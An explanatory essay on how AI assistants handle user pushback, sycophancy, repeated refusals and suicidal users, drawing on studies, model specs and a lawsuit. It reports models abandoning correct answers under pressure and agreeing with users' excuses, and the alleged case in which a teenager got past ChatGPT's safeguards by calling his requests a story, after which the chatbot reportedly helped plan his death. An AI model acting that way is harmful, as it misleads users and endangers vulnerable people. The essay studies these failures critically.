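$$P(\text{right}\mid\text{objection})=\frac{0.95\times0.2}{0.95\times0.2+0.05\times0.8}=\frac{0.19}{0.23}\approx0.83$$

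Out of 1,000 such answers, 950 are right and 50 are wrong. Users object to 190 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones, so 190 of the 230 objections are to correct answers. After an objection, the assistant should become less sure and reread the lease, but it shouldn't announce that the user is right.

How much an objection matters depends on how sure the assistant was to begin with.

| Confidence before the objection | Confidence after one objection |
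|---|---|
| 95% | 83% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 60% | 27% |

An assistant that was only 60% sure should think the user is probably right after the user objects. Always standing firm would therefore be as bad a rule as always giving way. It also matters who is objecting. If the user is a property lawyer who objects to 5% of correct readings and 90% of wrong ones, an objection should lower the assistant's confidence from 95% to about 51%.

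Suppose the assistant stands by its answer and the user writes, "It's ONE month." If a second, independent reader had raised this objection, the assistant's confidence would drop from 83% to 54%, and a third would take it to 23%. But it comes from the same person, who has looked at nothing new. People who have objected once usually object again when the assistant doesn't change its answer, whoever is right. If 90% of them do so when the assistant is right and 95% when it is wrong, its confidence falls only to about 82%.

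When a user gives a reason for objecting, the assistant can check it. If the user writes "clause 14 says one month", the assistant can read clause 14. It may find that the clause covers only the landlord, or that the assistant itself missed an amendment. It should base its answer on what it finds, not on how firmly the user insisted.

### How often models give way

Real models don't follow this arithmetic well. *SycEval* (Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues, 2025) challenged answers that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini had given to mathematical and medical questions. The models changed their answers to match the challenge in 58% of cases. They went from a wrong answer to a right one in about 44% of cases and from a right answer to a wrong one in about 15%.

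The first of these figures is less reassuring than it looks, because a model that gives way to anyone will also give way to people who are right. The 15% is a share of all the cases, including those where the model began with a wrong answer, so the failure rate among answers that were right at the start must have been higher. Rebuttals that cited sources led models into error most often. This is a problem for anyone who tells an assistant to change its mind only when it hears a reason, because people can invent citations and the assistant has to check them.

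Models can also stick too closely to their first answers. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind in Large Language Models* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues had models answer a question, receive advice from another model and answer again. The researchers showed the models their first answer in some runs and hid it in others. Seeing the answer made the models more confident in it and less likely to change it. Yet the models also gave opposing advice more weight, relative to supporting advice, than Bayes' rule prescribes.

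So the same model can stick to an answer because it gave that answer, and then overreact when someone criticizes the answer. Training a model simply to yield less would reduce the overreaction but might make the model stick to its own answers even more. Both studies used models that their developers have since replaced, and newer ones may well do better.

Anthropic looked for sycophancy in conversations where people asked Claude for personal guidance. It found sycophantic behavior in 38% of conversations about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, higher rates than for other subjects, according to a passage Simon Willison quoted in May 2026. These figures don't show how often Claude dropped a correct answer. But when someone describes a fight with their partner, Claude has only one side of the story and no document to check, such as a lease, so it could easily agree too much.

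Some disputes are about a company's rules rather than facts. In the October 2025 Spec, a user asks whether it's all right to read erotica with his wife, and the model says yes. He then asks why it won't help him write some. In one reply that OpenAI marks as wrong, the model tells him he has "made a really good case" and starts writing. In the recommended reply, the model keeps to the policy but explains it and admits that OpenAI has considered changing it. His argument may be good, but the model can't change the policy during a chat, whereas OpenAI could if it kept track of such complaints.

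The Spec's examples about delusions show how a model can stay truthful without arguing. In one, a user says that television newscasters can read his thoughts. The recommended reply is to ask whether he has ever thought something that the newscasters didn't mention. The model neither agrees with him nor calls him delusional.

In the next example, the user says the same thing is starting to stress him and asks why the newscasters are targeting him. OpenAI marks the earlier reply as inadequate for this message because it doesn't respond to his distress. In the better reply, the model says it can't tell him why they would single him out, suggests that he talk to a clinician or someone he trusts, and gives emergency contacts. His distress changes how the model should speak to him, but not its view of the newscasters.

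### "Don't send me that number again"

Suppose a woman tells an assistant that she has been thinking about killing herself. The assistant gives her a crisis line number. She replies, "I've called them before. Don't send me that number again."

Her refusal shows that she doesn't want the crisis line's number, but it is much weaker evidence of how much danger she is in. She might be in serious danger and refuse because her last call went badly, she fears that the police will come, or somebody in the next room would hear her. She might also refuse because she is in no danger and the assistant took a figure of speech literally.

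The October 2025 Spec tells the model to acknowledge a person's feelings, gently encourage them to seek more support when appropriate, and offer crisis resources, and never to change the subject or end the conversation. One reply that OpenAI marks as wrong begins "I am not a therapist" and moves almost directly to a helpline number. Giving only a helpline number therefore falls short of OpenAI's standard, even when the user hasn't declined it.

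The passage doesn't cover what the model should do next. It also has only user-level authority, so users can explicitly override it. Read literally, that would let the woman turn off all of the guidance, including the part about staying in the conversation, and not just the phone number. OpenAI presumably doesn't intend that, since the same document tells models to follow the spirit of their instructions as well as the letter, and commits the company to giving people easy access to safety-critical information.

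Anthropic's constitution, which deals with this more directly, lets users ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when they talk about personal struggles, provided there are no signs of risk. Businesses that build on Claude can't stop it from directing people to emergency services when a life is in danger. Under these rules, Claude could follow the woman's request on an ordinary bad day, but not tonight. Claude still has to decide how often to bring up help and in what words.

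The first reason to continue is that one question too many will annoy her, but if the assistant drops the subject and she dies, nobody can put that right. Suicidal feelings can also rise and fall within hours, so what she wants tonight may differ from what she wanted last week or will want tomorrow. And although she has turned down one kind of help, she is still writing to the assistant.

The case against repeating the number is just as practical. She already has it, so repeating it gives her no new option. She may take it as proof that the assistant isn't reading what she writes, or as an attempt to get rid of her. Pressure can also provoke reactance, and if she learns that a certain word always brings up the same paragraph, she can avoid the word, which deprives the assistant of information it would need to help her.

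These two arguments conflict only if sending the number is all the assistant can do. It could write, "I won't send it again. What happened when you called?" Her answer might show that she could text a service instead of phoning, or that she has a sister who would come over. The assistant can also ask plainly whether she is safe right now. If she later says she is about to act, it should bring up emergency help again, because the situation has changed since she told it not to.

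The assistant would learn little from the woman's second "don't" that it hadn't learned from her first, and she would learn just as little from its second phone number, so both need to say something new.

### Saying the same thing again

*Breakdowns in Conversational AI* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when a chatbot keeps answering an upset user in the same words. In one example, a user defends shoplifting by saying that the store has insurance, and the chatbot replies, "I cannot encourage illegal behavior." When the user asks why he should change if nobody gets hurt, the chatbot repeats its reply word for word. The paper calls this "refusal looping".

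Simulated users based on 298 dialogues, most of them about wrongdoing or moral dilemmas, each talked to five chatbots. In half of the conversations, the simulated user followed an emotional schedule. The user first described the situation with some detachment, grew judgmental and then angry, challenged the chatbot directly, and finally repeated the original position wearily and with finality.

Another model checked the conversations for seven kinds of breakdown, including repeated stock replies, formulaic sympathy and agreement with the user's excuses. It found at least one in 64% of GPT-4o's conversations without the schedule and 77% with it. For the smaller Llama-3-8B, the figures were 79% and 91%.

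These rates combine all seven kinds of breakdown, so they don't show how often chatbots repeat themselves. The standard for a breakdown also seems very strict, since even conversations built from harmless material contained one 93% of the time when the user followed the schedule. Three people checked a sample of 100 conversations and approved 92% of the labels, but they agreed with one another only modestly more than chance would predict. The simulated users got angry on schedule, whatever the chatbot wrote, so the study can't show that repetition made them angry.

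Still, Deng and colleagues sensibly want designers to aim for "repair rather than termination". A chatbot that won't approve of shoplifting can keep that position while acknowledging the user's point about insurance, explaining who else might bear the cost, and suggesting a way to put things right.

They also describe the opposite failure, in which a user says that one broken vase doesn't matter because stores are rich, and the chatbot agrees that it may not matter much. Chen and colleagues measured this capitulation in counseling models, so a developer who only made a chatbot sound kinder could make the problem worse.

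None of these examples is about suicide. A chatbot that keeps repeating its refusal to endorse theft still avoids endorsing it, but a helpline number helps only if the person uses it. The argument against word-for-word repetition is therefore stronger for a helpline number than for a rule.

### What developers and clinicians have measured

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model to respond better to people in distress. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced replies that fell short of its desired behavior by 65% to 80%. These are relative reductions, so if 10% of replies had been inadequate before, 2% to 3.5% would be inadequate afterward.

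OpenAI also defined the desired behavior. A companion post, *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, reports that clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 replies and found 39% to 52% fewer unsatisfactory ones from the updated GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. The clinicians agreed with one another on whether a reply was good 71% to 77% of the time.

The post estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was more than a million people a week. Even a low failure rate would affect many of them.

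*Evaluation of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Expert Clinicians in Suicide Risk Assessment* (McBain and colleagues, 2025) is an evaluation from outside the companies. Thirteen clinicians ranked 30 questions about suicide by how risky it would be to answer them, and the researchers put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. ChatGPT and Claude answered the very low-risk questions and never directly answered the very high-risk ones, as the clinicians would have wanted. The chatbots were inconsistent on the questions in between.

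That study tested single questions, so it provides little evidence about how assistants respond when a person turns down help and keeps talking. In August 2025 OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could weaken as a conversation went on. ChatGPT might point someone to a hotline when they first mentioned suicide, but many messages later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented.

In a lawsuit filed against OpenAI the same month, the parents of Adam Raine allege that this happened with their son, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide in April 2025. They say that ChatGPT gave him crisis resources, but that he could get around its safeguards by saying he was writing a story. They allege that the chatbot then helped him plan his death and discouraged him from confiding in his family. They also say that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm,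 but that nothing ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

In its November 2025 reply to the suit, OpenAI denied responsibility and said that ChatGPT had directed Adam more than 100 times to seek help. Seven more suits against the company followed that month, four of them over suicides.

The complaint's account is an allegation, and judging either side's version would require reading the full chat logs. But the two sides' figures don't contradict each other. A chatbot can recommend help a hundred times while the rest of what it writes makes help seem less necessary. If that happened here, more recommendations wouldn't have been enough. To find out whether its model handles such conversations well, a company should therefore look at what the model did after the person ignored its advice, not just how often it gave it.

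### Is it paternalistic to keep asking?

An adult who turns down help may have thought about that decision for years, and the assistant has known her for only ten minutes. Some people have suicidal thoughts for a long time without acting on them, and may value being able to mention them without triggering a safety procedure. On this view, an assistant that keeps bringing up her safety is treating her as a patient after she has asked it not to.

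False alarms strengthen the objection. If 1,000 of a million conversations involve someone in real danger, a detector that catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others will flag 900 people who are in danger and 9,990 who aren't. About eleven of every twelve people it flags will be in no danger.

The usual reply is that a needless question does little harm, while a missed crisis can lead to a death. With these numbers, the assistant would ask twelve people an extra question to reach one who is in danger, which seems well worth it. This reasoning supports only responses that place very little burden on the other eleven. It doesn't justify ending the conversation, calling the police on every alarm, or sending the same paragraph after each message.

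John Stuart Mill, who opposed paternalism, gave an older reply in *On Liberty* (1859). He considers a man about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a passer-by may seize him and turn him back without infringing his liberty, since he doesn't want to fall into the river. The purpose is to make sure he knows the bridge is unsafe. An assistant could defend asking a suicidal user one more question on similar grounds, as a way to find out whether the wish to die is settled or the product of two sleepless nights.

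However, Mill also thought that once the man has been warned of a danger that isn't certain, he should be free to take the risk, unless he is a child, delirious or too agitated to think. So the bridge example justifies a clear warning, but it justifies persistence only if the person can't think properly. Many people in a suicidal crisis may be in that state, but an assistant can only guess from text. It could easily treat the wish to be left alone as a symptom, as American addiction counselors once did with denial.

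A third reply is that the assistant doesn't force anyone to do anything, since the woman can close the app. That makes a repeated question much milder than being held on a locked ward, but not harmless. If she came to talk about her day and every answer returns to her safety, she doesn't get the conversation she wanted, and she may have no one else to talk to at three in the morning.

Anthropic's constitution says that if someone wants help with something legal that endangers only themselves, Claude should weigh their welfare against their freedom and generally lean toward freedom. A solo mountaineer should therefore get advice on the route along with a warning. A suicidal user gets different treatment because the danger is death and the wish to die may not last.

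In an intermediate case in the October 2025 Spec, a user who hasn't slept for two nights feels close to "universal truths" and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow. OpenAI treats this as a sign of mania. It rejects a reply that cheerfully lists flights and recommends one that encourages the user to rest and talk to a professional or someone they love.

That is probably good advice, and the user can still find a flight in a minute or two. But the recommended reply never mentions the flights, so the user can't tell whether the assistant missed the request, will search later or has decided not to. Elsewhere, the Spec says a model shouldn't mislead people by quietly following other instructions instead of theirs. The assistant could say, "I don't want to look for flights tonight, because you haven't slept and I'm worried about you." The user could then disagree, or ask again in the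 morning.
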